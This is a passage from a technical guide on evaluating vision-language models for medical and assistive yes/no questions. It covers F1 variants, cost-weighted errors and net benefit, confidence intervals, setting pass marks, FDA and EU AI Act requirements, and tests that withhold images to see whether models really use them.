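Real error rates may change with prevalence. The adversarial "no" questions are harder than the ones most users ask. With the random subset's false-alarm rates of 4% and 0.7%, the F1 scores at 5% prevalence would be 0.69 and 0.83. A hospital should measure the error rates on its own images and use its own prevalence in the formula. It should also ignore comparisons between F1 scores from sets with different shares of "yes" answers.

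*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) discusses a "skew-insensitive" F1, which is the F1 that a model would have at 50% prevalence. It equals 2r / (r + f + 1), where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. This score is easier to compare across tests because it removes the effect of each test's balance, but it can't show how many false alarms a radiologist will face, since that depends on the actual prevalence.

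### Giving misses more weight: F-beta

F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The F-beta score lets the tester change that:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2, the F2 score, each miss weighs four times as much as a false alarm. With β = 0.5 it weighs a quarter as much. On the counts from the adversarial subset, the two models change places:

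| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| F2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Piérard and colleagues give a formula for the β at which two models tie. For these two models, that β is about 1.05, so even a slight preference for finding objects over avoiding false alarms would put InternVL2.5-26B first.

F2 gives recall more weight than precision, which suits tests where a miss is the dangerous error, but it may still favor the model with more misses when the condition is rare. Piérard and colleagues show that the ranking of models at a given prevalence p depends only on β² × p / (1 − p). As the condition becomes rarer, this product shrinks, and every F-beta score ranks models more and more by precision alone. For F2, the product is 4 at 50% prevalence but only 4/19, or 0.21, at 5%, which is lower than the value of 1 for F1 on a balanced set. At 5% prevalence,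 F2 ranks PaliGemma2-3B first, at 0.71 against 0.49 for InternVL2.5-26B, even though PaliGemma2-3B misses three times as many objects. β would have to be above 4.6 to put InternVL2.5-26B first.

That ranking could still be the right one, since 686 false alarms are a lot to accept for finding 20 more objects. But the judgement about harm implied by β = 2 depends on the prevalence, and a tester who copies the value from another study has not made that judgement.

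Piérard and colleagues propose choosing β so that the resulting ranking is halfway between the rankings by precision and by recall. For 16 entries in a medical imaging competition, changing β produced 44 different rankings, and the halfway point was at β = 0.426. This rule is sensible for a competition not aimed at a particular use, but it is poorly suited to a hospital because the halfway point depends on which other models entered and doesn't account for what happens to a patient after a miss.

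### Averaging over several findings

A chest X-ray test usually covers several findings, whose results can be combined into one F1 score in two ways. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each finding and takes the mean. Micro-averaging first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all findings, then calculates F1 once. Suppose a model answers questions about three findings on 1,000 X-rays.

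| Finding | TP | FN | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 270 | 30 | 30 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 170 | 30 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Pneumothorax | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Macro-average | | | | 0.68 |
| Micro-average | 444 | 76 | 64 | 0.86 |

The micro-average hides the failure on pneumothorax because only 20 of the 520 true cases are pneumothoraces. If the model missed all 20, the micro-average would still be 0.86, while the macro-average would fall to 0.58. Macro-averaging suits high-risk questions better because it gives the rare finding as much weight as the others. But a failure on one finding lowers the macro-average less as the number of findings grows. With 13 other findings at 0.90, a model that never finds a pneumothorax still has a macro-average of 0.84, and the failure is visible only in the separate scores for each finding.

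*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) objects to any macro-averaging of F1, because the denominator of each finding's score depends on how often the model answered "yes" as well as on the number of true cases. A mean of recalls doesn't have this problem, since the number of true cases is the same for every model. The objection is a good reason not to base fine comparisons between models on macro-averaged F1, but the average is still useful as a warning that a model does badly on some finding.

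*ORIC* uses "macro F1" in another sense, to mean the average of two F1 scores, one calculated with "yes" as the positive answer and the other with "no". On a balanced set, always answering "yes" and always answering "no" then both score 33.3%, instead of 66.7% and zero. This is an improvement, but the averages can't be compared with ordinary F1 scores. On the adversarial subset, PaliGemma2-3B has an ordinary F1 of 86.6% and an average of 87.6%, while InternVL2.5-26B has an average of 84.6%, which is lower than its ordinary score. *ORIC* reports scores for GPT-5 of 88.56 on POPE and 78.61 on its own questions, which can be compared with each other but not with the F1 scores in other papers.

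### Word-overlap F1 for written answers

Some tests use "F1" to mean a score that compares free text with a reference answer. Precision is then the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the answer. These definitions don't use true and false positives in the sense used so far.

Suppose the reference is "fracture" and the model answers "no fracture". One of the answer's two words matches the reference, so precision is 0.5. The reference's only word appears in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.67, even though the answer contradicts the reference.

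Longer answers make this worse. If the reference is "there is no fracture of the left wrist" and the model answers "there is a fracture of the left wrist", seven of the eight words match and F1 is 0.88. The answer "normal wrist" would be correct but scores 0.20. F1 also ignores word order, so if a medicine label says "take one in the morning and two at night" and a model reads it as "take two in the morning and one at night", the model gets a perfect score.

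Word overlap is acceptable for checking roughly how much of a page a model has transcribed. For high-risk questions, it is much safer to break the answer into facts, such as whether there is a fracture and on which side, and mark each one right or wrong. Testers can then count the answers about the fracture like replies to a yes/no question.

### The argument over F1

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 performance measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. F1 was the only one that failed both of the paper's criteria. The first is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. The second is that it should either describe only statistical performance or explicitly account for the harm of each kind of error.

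Their example shows why the first failure matters. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a group of 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%, and at that cut-off ADNEX had an F1 of 0.82. The researchers then adjusted its probabilities to match the observed risk more closely. The adjusted model found more of the malignant tumours but also gave more false alarms, and its F1 fell. Someone choosing between the two versions by F1 would have kept the original, even though its probabilities were less accurate.

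This objection applies fully to a VLM only if someone uses F1 to choose its confidence cut-off. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives no probabilities that could be wrong. The second failure applies to any model. F1 penalises misses and false alarms equally and ignores true negatives, which are judgements about harm that nobody has stated or defended. A 10% cut-off for surgery, by contrast, means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour removed.

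F1 ignores true negatives. If a tester adds 10,000 questions about zebras in kitchens, and the model correctly answers each time that there is no zebra, its F1 doesn't change. As a partial defence, *What the F-measure doesn't measure* mentions that on a fixed set of questions, each true negative a model loses becomes a false positive, which lowers F1. The problem therefore arises mainly when someone compares scores from different sets of questions.

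Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, defend the score's omission of true negatives when there are too many to be of interest, as with the irrelevant documents a search engine doesn't return or the legitimate payments a fraud detector doesn't flag. The same holds when a VLM lists the objects in a photograph, because nobody can count everything it rightly left out. Hand and colleagues contrast these uses with medical diagnosis, where correctly recognising healthy patients can matter too.

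They also answer the complaint that F1 has no plain meaning. F1 / (2 − F1), which they call F-star, equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). It is the share of correct answers among cases where the object is present, the model says it is, or both. On the adversarial subset, F-star is 75% for InternVL2.5-26B and 76% for PaliGemma2-3B. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks models in the same order, so it doesn't remove any of F1's other faults.

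Piérard and colleagues show that every F-beta score, including F1, satisfies a set of conditions for a meaningful ranking, while the ordinary average of precision and recall doesn't. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low when either one is low. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.02 and a recall of 1. The ordinary average is 0.51, which looks passable, but F1 is 0.04. Still, Piérard and colleagues conclude that F1 is rarely the best compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by recall.

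Other measures have faults of their own. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews correlation is the correlation between the model's answers and the true ones, and it uses all four counts:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth. The next table gives these measures for the two models, first on the adversarial subset and then at 5% prevalence with the same error rates.

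| | InternVL2.5-26B, 50% | PaliGemma2-3B, 50% | InternVL2.5-26B, 5% | PaliGemma2-3B, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

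Accuracy is the least helpful at low prevalence. Always answering "no" would score slightly higher than PaliGemma2-3B's seemingly excellent 0.95. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't show that most of InternVL2.5-26B's "yes" answers are now wrong. The Matthews correlation does drop, but a value of 0.34 is hard to explain to a clinician. All three measures put PaliGemma2-3B ahead, but none shows that it misses one object in five.

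For a yes/no question, sensitivity and specificity are the best starting point, with precision calculated for the prevalence in the intended use. They measure the two kinds of error separately, and a reader can calculate everything else in the table from them. F1 is still worth reporting so that others can compare the result with published results on the same questions.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend other measures because all those in the table are improper at most clinically relevant cut-offs. They recommend a plot of predicted against observed risk and the area under the ROC curve, which is how often the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher probability than one without it. Both require probabilities that many VLMs don't supply. They also recommend net benefit, which subtracts a weighted share of false positives from the share of true positives. A tester can calculate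 it from the four counts once someone has decided how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case.

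## Choosing the pass mark

When buying a model, a hospital might require an F1 of at least 0.90 on the adversarial subset of POPE, which has 1,500 "yes" and 1,500 "no" questions. This pass mark would accept a model that raises no false alarms but misses 272 of the objects that are present (18%). It would also accept one that finds every object but wrongly reports 333 absent ones (22%).

With the same pass mark, a hospital could reject a model it would want. Under the limits suggested earlier for an X-ray queue, a model should move at least 95% of films with an untreated pneumothorax to the front, and at most 10% of the others. A model exactly at those limits has an F1 of 0.93 on a balanced set, but only 0.28 if 2% of the films show a pneumothorax.

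### Where the number could come from

Perhaps 0.90 is simply a round number. How strict it is then depends on details that the purchasing document may not mention. Neuhaus and Hein's tables give F1 scores for 17 models on the original POPE labels and on their corrected ones, and the number of models that pass ranges from none to all of them:

| Questions and labels | Models with an F1 of at least 0.90 |
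|---|---|
| Adversarial subset, original labels | 0 of 17 |
| Adversarial subset, corrected labels | 8 of 17 |
| Random subset, original labels | 12 of 17 |
| Random subset, corrected labels | 17 of 17 |

A buyer can at least use the best published score to see what is achievable. In early 2025, the best score on the original adversarial labels was 88.3%, achieved by Ovis2-8B, which still missed 14% of the objects. But a pass mark based on the best score changes whenever someone releases a better model, even though the harm from a wrong answer stays the same. The mark is also likely to be slightly too high, because the top score among many models is usually partly due to luck.

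Human performance on the same items is a better reference if it comes from the people who would otherwise answer. For a medicine label, that might be a sighted volunteer, and for an X-ray, a radiologist working at normal speed. Neuhaus and Hein didn't test people, but their relabelling allows a rough estimate of human performance. Treating the original MSCOCO labels as one person's answers and scoring them against the corrected labels gives about 1,154 true positives, 140 false positives and 33 false negatives on the adversarial subset. That is an F1 of 93.0%, compared with 93.1% for the best model.

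This doesn't make the model as good as a careful person, because the original annotators were working through a huge collection. Human scores also differ from test to test, so a tester has to collect them on the same questions the model answers.

The pass mark could also be based on the performance of the system being replaced. Innolitics, a medical-software company that republishes summaries of American device files, describes triage software for breast imaging with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. According to the file, both exceed the standard of care reported by the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, and Innolitics infers that exceeding it was the criterion. The comparison is weak if the two sets of figures come from different patients, since a test set with more obvious cancers would make any software look better. A hospital should therefore run the old and new systems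 on the same images. Beating the old system is necessary but may not be enough, because almost any model will beat a queue in order of arrival.

None of these sources accounts for the consequences of a wrong answer. To include them, someone has to judge how harmful each kind of error is.

### Putting a cost on each error

The next table shows the adversarial results under two sets of penalties, using the original labels, for the two models with nearly equal F1 scores. It also includes two baselines that ignore the question.

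| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 98 | 305 | 0 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 361 | 64 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Total if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 1,341 | 3,114 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Total if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 | 3,708 | 945 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

When misses are the serious error, PaliGemma2-3B has more than twice the weighted error of InternVL2.5-26B. When false alarms are the serious error, InternVL2.5-26B has almost four times the weighted error of PaliGemma2-3B. The two models tie when a miss counts 1.43 times as much as a false alarm.

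The last two columns give a useful minimum. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, PaliGemma2-3B does worse than answering "yes" to everything, and InternVL2.5-26B does only 11% better. Neither model would be worth using for that purpose on these questions, regardless of its F1 score.

The result also depends on how common the object is. If only 5% of 3,000 questions have the answer "yes" and the error rates stay the same, counting each miss as ten false alarms gives totals of about 784 for InternVL2.5-26B and 427 for PaliGemma2-3B. A miss would have to count as more than 27 false alarms before InternVL2.5-26B had the lower total. The weight given to misses therefore has to be considered together with how common the object is in the intended use.

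### From costs to a confidence cut-off

Some models give a probability that the answer is "yes", and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system says "yes". Call the probability q, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Saying "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. Saying "no" is wrong with probability q, so its expected cost is q × C_FN. "Yes" is cheaper when

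(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

and solving for q gives

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9%. With the costs reversed it is 10/11, or 91%. The second figure might suit the woman who asks whether a bottle is her warfarin, if a wrong "yes" is ten times as bad for her as a wrong "no". (Refusing to answer has a cost of its own and needs a separate cut-off.)

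A supplier who wants the highest F1 will choose a different cut-off. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can attain. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the "yes" answers and the true cases. If a case has probability q of being true, changing its answer from "no" to "yes" adds 2q to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2q is larger than the F1 already reached, so adding "yes" answers, starting with the most probable cases, raises F1 until q falls to half of F1.

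Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cut-off is never above 50%. A model whose best F1 is 0.87 would give the woman the answer "warfarin" once the probability reached 44%, even though the bottle is more likely to be something else. A contract that requires a high F1 gives the supplier a reason to use this cut-off.

The F1 cut-off implies a weighting of misses against false alarms that nobody has chosen. When the best F1 is 0.87, a miss counts as 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the object becomes rarer and the best F1 drops to 0.61, the ratio rises to 2.3, even though the harm from each error hasn't changed. Lipton and colleagues also show that a completely uninformative model maximises F1 by answering "yes" every time, which they call undesirable when few of the true answers are "yes". In an X-ray queue, this would send every film to the front.

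Both rules need probabilities that match how often the model is right. Qwen2.5-VL's overconfidence about pneumothorax would make either cut-off meaningless. In that case, the tester can try several cut-offs on a separate set of questions before the real test and choose the one with the lowest total loss.

### Net benefit

Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend, expresses the same trade-off in numbers of patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces it to a formula by Peirce. The formula multiplies the true positives by the profit from each one, subtracts the false positives multiplied by the loss from each one, and divides by the number of cases. Dividing the result by the profit gives

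net benefit = TP/n − (loss/profit) × FP/n

The profit from a true positive is the cost of the miss it prevents, so the ratio of loss to profit is C_FP / C_FN. Medical papers usually write this ratio as t / (1 − t), where t is the cost-based cut-off. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of treating a patient if the risk of disease is 5% or more. Choosing that cut-off means judging that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

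*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses screening for opioid misuse as its example and compares each system with treating everyone and treating no one. A system adds clinical value only if it has a higher net benefit than both. The equivalent comparisons for a yes/no test are a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". The next table gives net benefit per 1,000 questions, again calculated from the adversarial error rates.

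| | Miss costs 10 times as much, 50% prevalence | Miss costs 10 times as much, 5% prevalence | False alarm costs 10 times as much, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 455 | 24 | −736 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 396 | 36 | 185 |
| Always "yes" | 450 | −45 | −4,500 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PaliGemma2-3B's net benefit of 36 in the middle column means that using it is worth as much as finding 36 objects per 1,000 questions with no false alarms. Net benefit ranks models in the same order as total cost on the same questions. Its advantage is that a score below zero means using the model is worse than not using one.

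The main objection is that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure, as the irradiation paper itself says. But any pass mark implies a ratio between them, and clinicians can usually answer a more practical question, such as how many unnecessary checks they would accept to find one more pneumothorax. If they disagree, the tester can use a range.

*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for software that decides whether to send a tissue sample for expert review. The paper set the range of cut-offs it would interpret at 0.05 to 0.30. A missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary review at a cut-off of 0.05, and 2.33 times as much at 0.30. Over most of that range, the software had a higher net benefit than sending every sample for review or sending none.

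The same range would be enough to choose between the two POPE models. Across the whole range, InternVL2.5-26B is better at 50% prevalence and PaliGemma2-3B is better at 5%. A hospital in this position should spend its time measuring prevalence, because a more exact ratio of costs wouldn't change the decision.

### Allowing for chance

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate. For F1, a standard approximation to the 95% margin of error is

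margin = 1.96 × √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / ("yes" answers + true cases))

InternVL2.5-26B gave 1,763 "yes" answers on the adversarial subset and there were 1,500 true cases, so its F1 of 85.9% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. It scored 0.7 points lower than PaliGemma2-3B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin grows quickly when the object is rare. At 5% prevalence, PaliGemma2-3B's F1 of 61% would have a margin of almost 6 points, even with 3,000 questions.

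This calculation treats the questions as independent, but POPE asks six about each photograph. If a photograph is dark or cluttered, the model may get several of its questions wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for an average score such as accuracy:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + S / n²)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error and n is the number of questions. To get S, the tester takes every pair of questions about the same image, multiplies the two scores' differences from the average, and adds up the products, counting each pair twice. When errors cluster on the same images, the products are mostly positive, which widens the margin.

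If the six answers about each photograph were always all right or all wrong, POPE would in effect have 500 questions, and the margin on the F1 would be about 3.1 points. The actual margin is between 1.3 and 3.1 points. A tester can estimate the margin for F1 itself by repeatedly drawing 500 photographs at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The same problem arises in a hospital when the test includes several X-rays from one patient.

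*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such formulas on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and reports that the correction for groups can also fail on tests that small. For example, if a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula for accuracy gives a margin of error of zero, but a model with a 13% error rate would get all 20 right about 6% of the time.

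#### How many questions a strict limit needs

For low error rates, calculating the chance directly is better. Suppose the patient who asks about his own X-ray needs a model that answers "no" on fewer than 1% of films with an untreated pneumothorax. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of making no errors on n such films. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so if a model makes no errors on 299 films, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

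A test of that size also fails many models that are good enough. The last column gives the chance that a model passes if its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit.

| Errors allowed | Films needed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

All of these films must show an untreated pneumothorax, and each should come from a different patient. If 2% of a hospital's films qualify, the hospital would have to search about 15,000 to find 299. A limit of 5% is much easier to test, since 59 films without an error are enough.

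#### Which end of the interval has to pass

A model should pass only if the lower end of its interval, not just its score, reaches the mark. Otherwise a model whose true performance is slightly below the mark passes almost half the time. On the corrected adversarial labels, eight models scored at least 0.90, but only five of them have a lower end above 0.90 if the questions are independent. The fifth, LLaVA-OneVision, would also fail if the shared photographs widened its margin by about 30%.

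Makers of medical devices already do this. In one device file on Innolitics' site, software that detects pneumothorax and fluid around the lung had to have lower bounds above 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. For pneumothorax, sensitivity was 88.9% with an interval from 85.6% to 92.2%, so it passed by 0.6 points. The rule gives makers a reason to test on more patients, because with the same sensitivity on only 150 positive films, the lower bound would have been about 84% and the software would have failed.

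### What the answer key allows

Wrong labels can also put a pass mark out of reach for a model that answers every question correctly. Neuhaus and Hein checked the adversarial subset and found that about 140 of the "yes" labels and 33 of the "no" labels were wrong. A correct answer to any of those questions would be marked wrong.

The ambiguous questions, 207 labelled "yes" and about 110 labelled "no", make this worse. If the perfect model happened to agree with the original label on all of them, its F1 would be 94.0%, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes. If the perfect model agreed on half, its F1 would be 88.4%, below a pass mark of 0.90.

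The tester should estimate the error rate of the labels before setting the mark, which is essential when the limit is very strict. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model would be marked wrong on 1% of the questions, so the test can't show an error rate below 1%. The mark has a much clearer meaning once the tester has corrected the labels and moved the ambiguous cases to their own list.

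### Fixing the mark before the test

On the original adversarial labels, lowering the mark from 0.86 to 0.85 raises the number of models that pass from 8 to 14. Someone who has already seen the scores and prefers one supplier can easily find a reason for the lower figure. The mark therefore has to be in writing before anyone runs the model. So do the other choices that affect the result as much as the mark, such as the subset, the labels, the treatment of refusals, the confidence cut-off and the method for calculating the interval.

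Even with a pass mark fixed in advance, a pass gives less assurance if the supplier can try repeatedly. A model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test designed for 95% confidence. If a supplier submits 14 versions, all at the limit, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Versions of one model tend to make the same errors, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

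Training towards the test does more damage because the score no longer shows how well the model answers other questions. For example, further training improved PaliGemma on DASH-B but not on POPE. A supplier who knows that a contract depends on POPE could train a model on other MSCOCO photographs with questions in the same form. The model might then pass without getting any better at reading a medicine label.

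A buyer should keep its questions private, tell suppliers only whether they passed, and use new questions after a failed attempt. It should also ask suppliers how many times they have run any public test they quote.

### What regulators ask for

Neither the American rules for radiology triage software nor the EU's AI Act sets a numerical pass mark for accuracy, in F1 or any other measure. Both let the maker choose the number but require the maker to state explicitly how it tested the system.

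#### The United States

The American rules apply to software that, much like the model that sorts the X-ray queue, alerts clinicians to urgent images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed this software in class II, its middle risk class, in February 2018 and later added the rule to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 (FDA, 2020). FDA's product listing gives the submission type as a 510(k), which a maker files before selling the device.

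The rule's text, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers software that doesn't mark a place on the image or remove cases from the queue. Its "special controls" require the maker to provide:

- testing protocols and datasets specified in advance
- results on an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness, such as a shorter time until someone reviews the urgent images
- enough cases from important groups to give a confidence interval for each
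- pass/fail criteria for the software, with the results
- labelling that reports diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty.

The lower bounds of 0.85 in the device file were therefore criteria for that product, and the regulation does not set them. A device could meet them and still miss more than one pneumothorax in ten, which may be too many for a hospital where films wait hours to be read.

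The FDA upheld these requirements in 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that an October 2025 petition sought a partial exemption from 510(k) review for triage software and for software that detects or diagnoses disease. The FDA refused on 1 April, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's view that an earlier clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in developing such devices.

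#### The European Union

*Article 15* (European Commission), the AI Act's main provision on accuracy, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which might lead to more specific expectations later.

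Two other passages help to interpret "appropriate". The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties it to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the best published scores matter but don't decide the question alone. *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider who chose the pass mark after seeing the results would not meet that requirement.

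The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. Radiology software would normally fall under the later date. "High-risk" is a legal category here, so a phone assistant isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about warfarin.

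The requirements for medical devices may still change. A new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys a model before August 2028 may therefore have to write its own accuracy requirements into the contract.

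## Testing whether answers depend on the image and survive rewording

A model can reach any pass mark without using the images if it can infer the answers from the wording of the questions. It can also reach the mark with answers that would change if the user rephrased the question or moved the camera slightly. Accuracy and F1 reveal neither problem, because they compare one answer per question with the answer key. To detect these problems, the tester has to rerun the same questions, first without the images and then with new wordings and slightly altered images.

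### Running the test without images

A model's score on the same questions with the images withheld is its image-removed baseline. Asadi and colleagues measured it for Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six public tests. Three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The prompts stayed the same, and nothing told the models that the images were missing. The result is a ratio called the mirage score:

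mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept about 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the upper end.

Phantom-0 is a separate set of 200 questions without images, ten in each of 20 categories. It measures how often a model describes a picture that isn't there. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt, and every other reply counted as a mirage. The average mirage rate of more than 60% reported earlier came from asking these questions without further instructions. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. A tester should therefore use the same prompt as the finished product.

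The mirage score has a weakness, which is that it ignores chance. On balanced yes/no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time with images and 50% without them has a mirage score of 56%, although its answers without images are no better than tossing a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level first:

corrected retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

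The table applies both formulas to MicroVQA, whose questions have five options, so that chance is 20%.

| | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

Without images, two of the models still keep more than half of their advantage over guessing, while Gemini-3-Pro keeps a quarter. Gemini-3-Pro is also an exception to one of the main claims made by Asadi and colleagues, that for every model on every test, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Here it scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them.

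#### Ways of removing the image

How testers remove the image affects the model's accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Test builders often use such a prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they will miss some of them.

Replacing the image with a blank one can give a different result from removing it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) asked models to choose a driving action from a view of the road. SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action as it had with the real view in 90% of cases when a grey rectangle replaced the image, but in only 10% when there was no image at all. The second test alone would have suggested that the model relied on the image, so it is safer to run both. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* adds a test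 that cuts the image into small patches and shuffles them, keeping the textures but destroying the layout.

### Filtering out the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a given group of models:

1. Run every model on the whole test without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training questions, and delete what it can answer too.
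4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied it to three tests and three models, leaving out the optional third step.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
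| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |

Each test lost about three quarters of its questions. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on every test, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The new order is weak evidence, since it rests on about ten questions in one case and five in the other. The change on MMMU-Pro is still informative, because GPT-5.1 had been eight points ahead and lost the whole lead.

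Many of the deleted questions may have been sound. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would delete all of those. Because the filter keeps only questions that every model answered wrongly without the image, a model that repeats its blind answer when it can't make out the image will be wrong every time. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing on the remaining MicroVQA questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that weren't used in the filtering.

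B-Clean is unsuitable for yes/no questions. If a model answers "yes" whenever it has no image, the filter deletes every question whose correct answer is "yes", and a model that always answers "no" then gets a perfect score.

### What a high score without images shows

A high score with the images removed is good evidence that a model can do well on a test without using them. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its score can only have come from patterns in the questions and answer options, so doing well on ReXVQA doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray.

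Some tests are much harder to answer without the images. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from existing tests and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each. Without the images, six open models scored 1% to 9% on the new questions. On the original questions, they scored 5% to 9% without the images and 40% to 69% with them. Part of the difference from Asadi and colleagues' results may come from the format, since guessing among four or five options would usually score well above 1%. Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of the answers to the new questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone.

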